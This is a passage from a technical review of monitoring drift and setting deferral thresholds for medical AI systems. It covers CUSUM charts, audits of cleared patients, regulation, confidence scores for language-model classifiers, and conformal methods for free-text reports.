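The quickest warning comes from the image file, which normally records the machine's model and software version. A department can check these fields every day and learn of an upgrade before any scores have accumulated. Setting up this check takes some preparation, because manufacturers store the processing settings in different places, often as unexplained codes.

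The distribution of scores and the deferral rate are also available daily and need no diagnoses. They show large shifts quickly, and a jump like the one in Grampian would be visible within about a hundred exams. They are nearly useless for detecting a change like the milder pneumonia in the table, where the yield moves from 60.0% to 60.3%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 165,000 X-rays, and the difference could have many harmless causes.

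Within weeks, the department also has clinicians' readings of the deferred cases. The most useful are those that scored just above the threshold, because they give an early hint about the patients who were cleared. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and radiologists normally find pneumonia in 2% of patients who score between 0.10 and 0.15. If that figure rises to 5%, patients who score just below 0.10 are probably at higher risk too, although this is an extrapolation because no one has read their films.

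Rising agreement between clinicians and the AI is hard to interpret, because it can mean that the AI has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to judge it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, give the example of software that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If staff treat the patient and the pressure never drops, the warning looks like a false alarm, so the software's record looks worse the more episodes it helps prevent.

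The slowest signal is disease that appears later in patients the system cleared. Pneumonia may take weeks to appear, and breast cancer a year or more. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome alongside a slow one, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

### One control chart, step by step

A deferral rate varies from day to day by chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until chance is an unlikely explanation. In the example below, a department normally clears 60% of X-rays and wants to know if the share has risen to about 73%.

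1. Write down the normal rate, p₀ = 0.60, and the rate worth detecting, p₁ = 0.73.
2. Give each X-ray points equal to the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at p₁ than at p₀. A cleared X-ray gets ln(0.73/0.60) = 0.20, and a deferred one gets ln(0.27/0.40) = −0.39. Dividing both by 0.2 gives +1 and −2.
3. Start at zero and add the points for each X-ray in order. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero, so that a long quiet spell can't hide a later rise.
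4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit chosen in advance.

The total rises by 1 point for each X-ray the system clears and falls by 2 for each one it defers. If the system clears two X-rays, defers one and clears two more, the total goes 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. At the normal yield, the total falls by an average of 0.2 points per X-ray and keeps returning to zero. At a yield of 75%, it rises by an average of 0.25 points per X-ray.

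The limit determines how often the chart gives a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change. The averages below follow from the two point values.

| Alarm limit | X-rays between false alarms | X-rays to an alarm if the yield rises to 75% | X-rays to an alarm if it rises to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,360 | 68 | 310 |
| 30 | 10,300 | 108 | 840 |
| 40 | 73,100 | 148 | 1,840 |

At 100 X-rays a day, a limit of 20 gives a false alarm every two weeks, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. A limit of 40 gives one every two years and delays the detection of a large rise in the yield by less than a day. However, a small rise, such as one to a yield of 65%, takes about 18 days to detect instead of 3. A department also needs a second chart to detect falls in the yield.

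These averages apply when every X-ray has the same chance of being cleared. A Monday clinic may see sicker patients than a Friday one, and such swings make false alarms more common. In one set of simulations in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, ordinary charts designed to give a false alarm every 400 observations gave one roughly every 270 to 300. Risk-adjusted charts, which compare each result with what is expected for that kind of patient, stayed close to 400.

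### Drift detection tried on hospital data

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested charts of this kind on two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. They simulated live use by running stored X-rays through the system. The charts adjusted for age and sex and were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report each finding.

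On 898 X-rays at the first site, the charts raised four alarms. One product began to report one finding more often and two findings less often, and the other began to report one finding more often. Luis and colleagues ran a separate chart for each finding, product and direction of change, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and did not correct for the number of charts. Eighty charts would produce about four alarms by chance, so some of their alarms may be false, as they say.

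The platform also flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of these had a real problem such as poor positioning. But the cut-off for "unusual" came from the same X-rays and was set to flag a little under 10% of them, so the count doesn't show drift. Applying the cut-off to later images would be more informative.

At the second site, four junior radiologists accepted the AI's output in about 70% of cases at the start and, according to the fitted trend, about 83% by the tenth session. Acceptance stayed near 72% among the experienced radiographers at the first site. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the juniors learned when to trust the AI or began to trust it too much.

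The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, so the team lost the second site's image and output records before analysing them. A hospital that may need to trace a problem back over a year has to keep its logs at least that long.

Luis and colleagues cite monitoring programmes already running at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. Their own study shows that a platform can calculate these signals within a hospital, but nobody acted on the signals, so it doesn't show that doing so prevents harm.

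### Auditing the patients nobody reads

Cleared patients leave without a diagnosis, so the department's records can't show how much disease the AI misses. The tuberculosis studies that tested only high scorers had the same problem. Someone has to read a random sample of the cleared exams to find out before the patients fall ill.

The sample has to be large. In the mammography data that Bernstein and colleagues studied, clearing exams that scored 0.05 or below gave a false omission rate of 0.12%. Suppose a programme wants to notice if this doubles to 0.24%. With p₀ and p₁ for the two rates, the number of exams to audit is approximately

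n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The value 1.645 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The calculation gives about 6,700 exams, which would contain about 8 cancers at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The programme can't hit both targets exactly because the alarm threshold must be a whole number of cancers. An alarm at 13 or more would detect the doubling 81% of the time and have about a 7% chance of being triggered falsely at the old rate.

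This assumes that the audit finds every cancer. Radiologists had recalled only 30 of the 49 women with cancer in that low-scoring group. If the auditors detect the same share, the rates they see will be about 0.07% and 0.15%, and the audit will need about 10,900 exams. Mixing the audited exams into the ordinary reading list unmarked helps, because readers then don't know which ones the AI has cleared.

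A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and clears 36% of them would clear 18,000. If it audited a tenth of those, it would need six years to read 10,900 exams, and the audit would reduce the yield from 36% to about 32%.

A modest audit therefore can't give early warning of a doubling in the false omission rate, but it can detect a much larger rise. If the rate rose tenfold, to 1.2%, an alarm set at two cancers in 300 audited exams would detect the rise 87% of the time, provided the readers found every cancer. The same programme would audit 300 exams in two months.

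Follow-up, by contrast, covers all 18,000 cleared women. They would have about 22 cancers within a year at the old rate and 43 at the doubled one, a difference that is easy to see. But the results come at least a year late, and they may undercount missed cancers at first because some that a radiologist would have found at screening won't cause symptoms within the year. A programme needs both methods, and a link to a cancer registry so that it also learns of women diagnosed elsewhere.

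Checking each patient group separately takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. With cancer in 0.8% of exams, that means roughly 19,000 to 25,000 exams per group.

### Why deferral doesn't protect against drift

The model calculates its confidence from the image, so whatever distorts the score also distorts the confidence. Unfamiliar images therefore may not make the model less certain, and a system that defers uncertain cases may fail to defer them.

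Suppose an upgrade halves the odds of pneumonia that the model assigns to every X-ray. An X-ray that used to score 0.16 now scores about 0.09 and falls below the 0.10 threshold. The model's confidence that the X-ray is clear has risen from 84% to 91%, although nothing about the patient has changed. The same happens to every X-ray that used to score between 0.10 and 0.18, so the system defers fewer patients when it should defer more.

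Most selective prediction methods assume that the patients or images in use resemble those in training, as Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. They distinguish three sources of error: hard cases of a familiar kind, cases whose true diagnosis isn't among the model's options, and familiar diagnoses in images that look different from the training images. They propose confidence scores meant to work for all three but leave the choice of threshold to future work.

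In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested whether accuracy rises steadily as a system answers fewer cases. When the task was to predict later film ratings from earlier ones, confidence based on the amount of past data did no better than abstaining at random. Having more old ratings helps little once tastes have changed. Confidence based on disagreement between several models worked better but didn't fully solve the problem. This test didn't involve patients, but a hospital could make a similar mistake if it trusted a score more because the model had seen thousands of X-rays from a scanner the hospital had since replaced.

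A separate check for unusual images would probably catch a child's X-ray sent to an adult model, but it may miss a change in sharpness that a radiologist can hardly see. An unusual image also isn't necessarily one the model gets wrong. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, warns that a system relying on such checks will interrupt clinicians over unusual but easy cases and release confident errors on hard cases that look ordinary.

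### After an alarm

The safe first response to drift is to stop using the software to clear patients on the affected machine or site and have clinicians read every case. The software can keep running silently to collect scores. A department that has cut its reading staff in proportion to the share of patients the software clears will not have enough readers to do this.

After a CUSUM chart signals a possible change, the next step is to check the data. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied these charts to newborn babies in poor condition, recommends doing this before any other investigation because a signal doesn't prove that care has got worse. A duplicated batch of files or a changed field in the hospital's records can also trigger one.

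If the change is real, the AI may already have wrongly cleared some patients. The last time the chart stood at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the change began. With the alarm limit at 40, the department would have about 110 cleared X-rays to re-read if the yield had jumped to 75%, or about 1,200 if it had crept up to 65%. With 1,200 to re-read, it should begin with those closest to the threshold.

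The repair depends on the cause:

| What the investigation finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| Scores have shifted, but the model still ranks patients well | Re-set the threshold for the affected machines |
| Scores no longer match the observed risk | Recalibrate the scores, then set the threshold again |
| Disease has become more common | Lower the threshold if the limit is on the false omission rate |
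| The model no longer separates sick from healthy patients | Retrain or replace it, and keep reading everything meanwhile |

Feng and colleagues note that simple updates such as recalibration are often highly effective. Retraining can correct more complicated changes, but it needs more data and can make the model worse. Kelly and colleagues likewise expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate drift but think large changes in imaging will require retraining. Undoing the upgrade would be simpler, but Mackenzie and colleagues warn that this is sometimes impossible.

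The quickest way to re-set a threshold is to move it until the system clears the same share of patients as before. This is reasonable after a scanner upgrade, when only the images have changed, but dangerous when the patients have changed. If pneumonia became twice as common and the department in the example adjusted the threshold to keep clearing 600 patients in 1,000, it would raise the threshold and miss even more cases.

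A new threshold then needs the same kind of test as the original, on fresh cases. A hospital can rarely collect enough of them after every update, but for a new version of the AI, it can instead run the old and new versions on the same stored exams with known outcomes and compare them in an afternoon.

A scanner upgrade is harder to test in advance, because the AI reads processed images and hospitals rarely keep the raw data that the new software would need. They can upgrade one machine first and spend a few weeks comparing the AI's scores on exams from that machine with its scores on exams from the others. During those weeks, clinicians would read every exam from the upgraded machine. In Grampian, the cause was so clear because the upgrades were staggered.

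### Rules on planned changes and monitoring

In the United States, a manufacturer can agree some changes with the FDA in advance and then make them without a new application. In 2022, Feng and colleagues described a system in which algorithms had to stay locked after approval, but at the end of that year Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. A plan can cover adjustments that differ between sites, so it could specify how to re-set a threshold at each hospital and what test the new threshold must pass.

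US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and the FDA can order further surveillance of some products. A slow rise in missed disease may never appear in these reports, because no one connects a late diagnosis with an exam that the software cleared a year earlier.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk and to report serious incidents. The AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including a duty on the organisations that use them, once those provisions apply to medical devices. The Act requires a new assessment for substantial modifications, but these don't include changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the initial assessment. A hospital that alters a device beyond what the manufacturer allows can take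 on the manufacturer's legal obligations, so before buying the product it should settle who may change the threshold.

Since June 2025, stricter surveillance rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to collect safety data throughout a device's life and to report serious incidents within set deadlines. The British regulator, the MHRA, and its counterparts the FDA and Health Canada jointly published guiding principles for change control plans in 2023, but those principles aren't law.

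These rules place most of the monitoring on the manufacturer. Feng and colleagues see that as a conflict of interest and want an independent body to do the monitoring. The manufacturer also can't audit cleared patients unless the hospital reads their exams and shares the results. None of the rules specifies a size for that audit, so the hospital has to set one in its own protocol and budget for the readers.

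## Language models that choose from a fixed list of answers

A language model can work as a classifier if the prompt asks it to pick one answer from a fixed list, which may be as short as "benign" and "malignant". *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) uses the five urgency levels of the Emergency Severity Index and tests models on conversations built from 4,041 emergency visits. Each answer either matches the reference or doesn't, so coverage, the false omission rate and the other measures mean the same as they do for any classifier. The confidence score is harder to obtain. An image classifier gives every class a number, but a language model produces text, so a team has to choose how to get a number from the model.

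### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, combine these into a score for an answer of k tokens by taking their geometric mean:

score = exp[(1/k) × Σ log P(token i, given everything before it)]

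An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The score measures how likely the wording was, given the preceding text. If a model first writes an argument that concludes that the patient has appendicitis, the word "appendicitis" is nearly certain to follow, even if the argument is weak. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes one model whose high answer probabilities predicted correct answers when it answered directly, but wrong answers when it reasoned first.

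A team can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. The model generates that figure as text, like the rest of its output, with no guarantee that it matches how often the model is right. A third option is to run the same case several times and measure how often the answers agree.

The fourth source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) average the last layer's activations over the whole answer, which gives 5,120 numbers per case. They then train a small classifier to predict the diagnosis from those numbers.

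| Source of confidence | What it needs | Extra cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A model or service that reveals them | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Only a suitable prompt | A few more tokens |
| Agreement across runs | Repeated runs and a way to compare answers | About five times the computing for five runs |
| Classifier on activations | Access to the model's internals and labelled cases for training | Very little after training |

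### Agreement and probability compared

Zhang and colleagues tested an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps, on locally controlled computers. The agent questioned a simulated patient, requested test results and gave a single diagnosis. The 551 cases came from the records of one American hospital, and every patient had one of seven diseases, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism.

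The agent wrote each diagnosis in its own words, so the team couldn't simply count matching answers. Instead, the team ran each case five times and used a second program to score how similar each pair of diagnoses was. The consistency score is the average similarity over all ten pairs. If four runs give the same diagnosis and the fifth gives another with similarity s, the average is (6 + 4s)/10, which reaches 0.90 only when s is at least 0.75. A threshold of 0.90 therefore requires the runs to be nearly unanimous, although a case can still pass if a run gives a different diagnosis with similar wording.

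| Rule | Cases kept | Accuracy among them | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every case | 551 (100%) | 90.6% | 52 |
| Consistency of at least 0.90 | 272 (49.4%) | 98.9% | 3 |
| Token probability of at least 0.98 | 124 (22.5%) | 97.6% | 3 |

Both filters let three errors through, but the consistency filter kept more than twice as many cases. Deferring half the cases at random would have left about 26 errors.

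Agreement was also a better signal of missing information than token probability. In a second experiment, the team removed the history from the simulated patient's instructions, so the patient made up symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but the token probabilities hardly changed, and for pneumonia they rose as accuracy fell. A hospital that filtered on probability might not notice that its agent was working from bad information.

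The 98.9% should be treated with caution because the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 2.8%, and Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 551 cases they tested it on. Another language model decided whether each diagnosis matched the record, and it disagreed with doctors on 7.7% of the 181 cases they reviewed. Disagreements may be rarer among the kept cases, but an error rate of 1.1% is still small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Because every patient had one of the seven diseases, the study can't show how often the agent would wrongly clear a sick patient.

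For an outside test, the team ran a different model on VivaBench, a set of 990 cases from published case reports. Accuracy among kept cases peaked at 89.9%, at a threshold of 0.85 and 32.0% coverage. About one kept case in ten was wrong, compared with one in ninety on the hospital records. The published cases are deliberately difficult, so accuracy might be higher in an ordinary emergency department, but a threshold of 0.90 doesn't guarantee 99% accuracy elsewhere.

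### Why repeated runs agree on the same wrong answer

Every run samples from the same model with the same prompt, so agreement between runs measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct. If a model has a 95% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, five runs will all give that answer 77% of the time. Adding runs measures the consistency more precisely but doesn't make the answer any better.

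*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a case where the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Such an error gets the highest possible agreement score, so a threshold on agreement can defer it only by deferring every case.

Models that reason before answering may be more prone to this. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same models and calculated how often two wrong answers to a question coincide:

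C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question and n_a is the number that chose wrong option a. If six of eight runs are wrong, five choosing B and one choosing C, the result is 20/30, or 0.67. If wrong answers to a four-option question were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match only a third of the time. On difficult science questions with four options, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model when reasoning was on, and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger one.

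This means a team can't treat agreement among reasoning runs as it would agreement among independent doctors. The models still made fewer errors with reasoning, so this is not a reason to turn it off. The questions came from mathematics and general academic tests, and the size of the effect in triage is unknown.

The agent's confident errors suggest how this happens with patients. In one VivaBench case with high blood calcium, the agent diagnosed multiple myeloma when the answer was primary hyperparathyroidism. Zhang and colleagues describe such errors as anchoring on a familiar pattern and neglecting the evidence that would have distinguished the two diseases. The same misleading pattern is present in every run. Other apparent errors came from the reference diagnoses. One patient's radiology report supported the agent's diagnosis of epiploic appendagitis, but the hospital's coding system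 had no specific code for it and the record listed diverticulitis instead.

The order of the options can also produce false agreement. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. A team can shuffle the list between runs so that a model's preference for the first option shows up as disagreement.

Using ten runs instead of three reduced the errors among the cases the agent kept from seven to one, but also reduced coverage from 51.7% to 46.3%. Extra runs help when wrong answers agreed by chance, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

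### Stated confidence, alone and with activations

Strong and colleagues' system reads reports of lower-back MRI scans and decides whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the spine. One hundred reports gave 1,800 yes-or-no labels, about 95% of them "no", and the team tested the system on 540 of these labels. A small open model stated a probability for each label, and the classifier on the model's activations gave a second probability.

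The activation score worked much better than the stated probability. Averaged over all deferral rates, the error among kept labels was about 0.3% when the team ranked and classified cases by the activation score, and 1.3% when it used the stated probability. The average calibration error was 1 percentage point for the activation score and 27 points for the stated probability. Because there were so few "yes" labels, the low error rates are weak evidence about missed disease. The reported recall of 0.91 for the combined score appears to be an average over the "yes" and "no" labels. If so, the model found only about 82% of the narrowings before any deferral.

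The deferral is "guided" because the clinician also gets the model's prediction, with the main reason for the finding and the main reason against it. Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 least certain cases. When their answer differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and they were more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong. Some of the gain may come from learning that the model's answer was different, and specialists might gain less. Still, the result suggests that giving clinicians a reason may help more than only telling them that the model has deferred.

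Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, rely on stated confidence alone but recalibrate it first. Their language model never sees the CT scan. It reads a sentence describing a lung nodule's size, position, edges and texture, and states how confident it is that the nodule is malignant. With c for the stated confidence, the calibrated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(A × log(c / (1 − c)) + B)])

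where labelled cases determine A and B. The system accepts the model's answer when p is at most 0.22 or at least 0.78. It sends the rest to an image-reading network, not to a clinician.

The language model gave the final answer for 76.5% of the 955 nodules. The two models together were wrong on 13.1%, counting both missed cancers and false alarms, compared with 17.0% for the language model alone and 14.9% for the image network alone. Islam and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the combined error, which is 25.6% for the worst of five test groups. The exact binomial bound would be about 22%, but neither bound is low enough for unsupervised use.

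Recalibration raised coverage from 65.5% to 76.5% at the same cut-off, and Islam and colleagues take this as evidence that recalibration improves routing. But it also changes what the cut-off means, so a looser cut-off on the raw scores might have covered just as many cases.

The choice of data makes the task easier than triage. Radiologists' ratings supplied both the features in the description and the label the model had to predict, and no tissue samples confirmed the label. The team also left out every nodule with an intermediate malignancy rating, which are the cases a deferral system most needs to recognise. In practice, someone would have to examine each nodule to describe it, so settling 76.5% of cases would reduce the reading by less than that.

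### Two thresholds from stated costs

In *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models images from inside the bladder and asked for the probability of each of four tissue types. Adding the probabilities of the two malignant types gives the probability of cancer, p. They set a penalty of 2 for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for a deferral, then searched for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total penalty.

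If the probabilities were calibrated, the thresholds could be calculated without a search. Calling an image benign has an average loss of 2p, which is less than 0.15 when p is below 7.5%. Calling it malignant has an average loss of 1 − p, which is less than 0.15 when p is above 85%. For GPT-5 with the most detailed prompt, the search gave thresholds of 5% and 85%, close to the calculated values.

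At those thresholds, GPT-5 settled 889 of 1,433 ordinary white-light images (62.0%) with 98.1% accuracy, 99.1% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity. The published rates imply about 6 missed tumours and 11 false alarms. They also imply that the model called only about 198 images benign, or about 14% of the total, and that about 3% of those showed a tumour. Most of the 62% coverage came from confirming tumours, so the system would save a department far less reading time on normal images than the coverage suggests.

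Prat and colleagues penalise a missed tumour as much as 13 reviews and only twice as much as a false alarm. They don't derive these ratios from patients or clinicians. A higher penalty for misses would lower the benign threshold and shrink the yield further. With the smallest model, deferring every case gave the lowest total penalty.

All 1,433 images came from 23 patients. The team split the data by image rather than by patient when it set aside 287 images for choosing the thresholds, so pictures of the same tumour could be in both sets. It then reported results on all 1,433, including those 287. Even if the system had worked perfectly for all 23 patients, it could still fail in up to 12% of patients like them.

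### How each team set its threshold

| | Share kept | Error among kept cases | Separate cases for the threshold? | Misses counted separately? | Outside site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 49.4% | 1.1% | No | No | No, only published case reports |
| Strong and colleagues | About 95% | 0.3%, averaged over all deferral rates | No, the test cases' own ranking set it | Only before deferral | No |
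| Islam and colleagues | 76.5% | 13.1% for both models together | No, pooled test predictions set it | Only against other readers' ratings | No |
| Prat and colleagues | 62.0% | 1.9% | Partly, because the results include the tuning images | Yes | No |

None of the four studies fixed a threshold and then tested it unchanged on new patients from another hospital. Strong and colleagues used a second set of reports but trained a new model for it. The studies show that these confidence signals can rank cases usefully, but the error rates they report are not yet evidence that any of the thresholds is safe.

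Conventional classifiers also compete best with language models when the answers come from a fixed list. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Language models without task-specific training did substantially worse than smaller networks trained for the task. On 5,000 held-out records, adding a deferral rule raised accuracy from 71.5% to 84.4% at 72.3% coverage. A team with enough labelled cases to test a language model properly may also have enough to train a simpler classifier, and should compare the two.

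### What carries over and what needs extra work

When each answer is either right or wrong, most of the earlier procedure applies unchanged. The error limit, the deferral curve, the test on separate patients, the silent local run and the audits after go-live don't depend on where the score came from. The required sample sizes are no smaller, so at five runs per patient, a test on 3,000 cleared patients takes at least 15,000 runs.

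The list needs checking because it may not include the patient's condition, or there may be too little information to choose any answer. Ali and colleagues include an "unknown" category separate from deferral. A premature choice can also be scored as correct. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a model chose the triage level that matched the reference, but the reviewing clinician thought the case needed more time before anyone could commit to an answer.

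The prompt is part of the system, so the team has to settle it before the final test, along with the order of the options, the sampling settings and the number of runs. In the bladder study, the detailed prompt barely changed GPT-5's accuracy but significantly improved its probabilities, which moves cases across a threshold. Rewording the nodule descriptions without changing the facts lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.907 to about 0.87. For the on-premise agent, replacing the program that compares diagnoses raised coverage from 62.6% to 73.9% at a threshold of 0.85, with no gain in accuracy. Trying several prompts on the test cases and reporting the best creates the same bias as doing this with thresholds. Prat and colleagues compared 12 combinations of model and prompt.

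The model version has to stay fixed too. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely. One that uses a commercial service needs the supplier to name the exact version and give notice before withdrawing it. Several of the models in these studies are already old, and a newer one may well be more accurate, but the thresholds set for the older models can't be reused for it.

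Overlap between test cases and training data is a larger problem for language models than for most image classifiers, because language models are trained on vast collections of text and images that outsiders can't inspect. The bladder images have been public since 2023, the lung nodules come from a public dataset, and VivaBench draws on published case reports. A model that was trained on a case and its answer may answer correctly in every run. Accuracy and agreement between runs would then be higher than for new patients, and the threshold would seem safer than it is. These studies don't show that this happened, but their designs can't rule it out. The best protection is to test on unpublished local cases from after the model's training data ends.

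## Free-text answers, reports and multi-step agents

Suppose the model that scored chest X-rays for pneumonia now also writes the radiology report. For one patient, it reports a normal heart size, no fluid around the lungs and signs of pneumonia in the left lower lobe. All three statements are true, but the report doesn't mention a nodule in the right lung that could be cancer. Every measure so far has relied on counting wrong answers, and it isn't obvious how to count an omission.

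### What counts as an error

Free text has no finite list of possible answers, because the same meaning can be worded in countless ways. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that this makes open-ended answers incompatible with standard conformal prediction, which checks every label on a list. A team therefore has to choose whether to count errors by statement, by report or by some other unit, and the choice changes the error rate. If a report makes ten statements and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 18% of such reports contain at least one false statement, so a supplier could truthfully quote either 2% of statements or 18% of reports.

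Both figures give a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong appointment date. They also don't count the omitted nodule, because an omission isn't a false statement. Shorter reports tend to contain fewer false statements and more omissions, so a team that counts only false statements will favour a model that leaves things out.

Agents add another difficulty because the questions they ask determine what evidence they get. An agent that never asks a patient with a severe headache how suddenly the pain began may diagnose migraine and miss a bleed in the brain. Nothing in the conversation then contradicts migraine, so the agent's confidence may be high. Repeated runs may not reveal the gap either, since they may all skip the same question.

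### Expert judgement of whole answers

The most direct repair is to turn each answer back into a yes-or-no case:

1. Write down what makes an answer unacceptable, for example any error or omission that could change the patient's care.
2. Have two clinicians compare each answer with the images, the records and the patient's later course, without seeing the confidence score. A third settles disagreements.
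3. Count the unacceptable answers among those the threshold would release, and calculate the exact binomial bound as before.
4. Set a separate, stricter limit for errors that could delay emergency care.

This catches the missing nodule because the reviewers check the report against the patient's images. It is also expensive, so many studies, including the test of the on-premise agent, use a language model as the judge. If a judge overlooks 30% of unacceptable answers, a true error rate of 5% appears as 3.5%. Clinicians therefore need to recheck a random sample, including answers the judge accepted.

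### Deleting doubtful claims

Another approach, called conformal factuality, keeps the answer but removes the claims most likely to be false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, and label each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim, for example by how well a reference text supports it.
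3. For each answer, record the highest score given to a false claim, or zero if it has none.
4. Sort these figures from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration answers.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and join the rest into a paragraph.

With 99 calibration answers and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th figure. The chance that a new answer still contains a false claim is then at most 10%, provided the new answers resemble the calibration answers.

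Deleting a true claim can be dangerous too. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the model writes "take ibuprofen for the pain", which scores 0.93, and "don't take ibuprofen if you have kidney disease", which scores 0.74. The filter keeps the advice and deletes the warning. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that keeps or removes claims based on a map of how they depend on each other, but a correct map, which the extension needs, may not exist in practice. Many systems instead ask a language model to rewrite the remaining text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this rewriting can introduce new false claims, and proposes sampling whole answers from a high-confidence region so that no repair is needed.

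The guarantee also counts an empty answer as correct. If the filter empties 60% of answers, and 10% of all answers still contain a false claim, then a quarter of the non-empty answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately for non-empty answers and check whether enough correct information remains to answer the question. At strict targets, the filters they tested kept few of the true claims and often left nothing useful.

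The guarantee failed when Chen and colleagues set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from smaller open models. Accuracy fell below the target, by a large margin on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy but produced many more empty answers.

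These tests used biographies, mathematics and search-engine questions, and gave the model a reference text meant to be sufficient for the answer, which is seldom available for a patient. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies claim-level control to medical questions, but labels each claim only as correct or incorrect, so a wrong dose counts the same as a minor error.

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* addresses omissions by setting the threshold so that a summary keeps a document's important sentences. This suits a discharge summary drawn from existing notes. It can't restore the nodule in the example, because no sentence mentions it.

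### Releasing only reports that meet a standard

Conformal alignment leaves the text unchanged and selects which reports to release. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, tested it on chest X-ray reports written by a model. The program CheXbert extracts 14 labels, such as whether there is pneumonia, from both the model's report and the radiologist's. The model's report meets the standard if at least 12 labels match.

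A new X-ray has no radiologist's report yet, so a second, smaller model predicts whether the generated report would meet the standard, largely from how much several generated reports on the same X-ray differ. Gui and colleagues train it on one part of the labelled reports and use the rest for calibration. Each new report gets a p-value:

p = (1 + failing calibration reports that score at least as high) / (calibration reports + 1)

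The same selection step as in StratCP then determines which reports to release, keeping the expected share of released reports that fail the standard within a set limit. Across 500 runs, the average share stayed within that limit. Gui and colleagues conclude that about 500 labelled reports are enough.

That number is too small for a strict budget. In the experiments, 150 of the 500 labelled reports (30%) go to calibration, so no p-value can be below 1/151, or 0.66%. With a budget of 1%, the selection step must therefore release either at least 66% of the waiting reports or none. A hospital whose model writes good reports for only half its patients would usually have no reports released. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) develops variants that train on the full labelled sample, which makes better use of scarce expert reports.

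The standard is a bigger problem. One of CheXbert's 14 labels is "no finding". Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung and nothing else, and the model writes a normal report. The labels for collapsed lung and "no finding" are wrong, but the other 12 match, so the report passes. The guarantee can hold exactly even when the system releases reports that miss an emergency. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert and human reviewers can disagree and suggest using human labels instead. With human labels, the same method would control a more meaningful error, but it would require several hundred expert reviews.

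### When an agent may stop and decide

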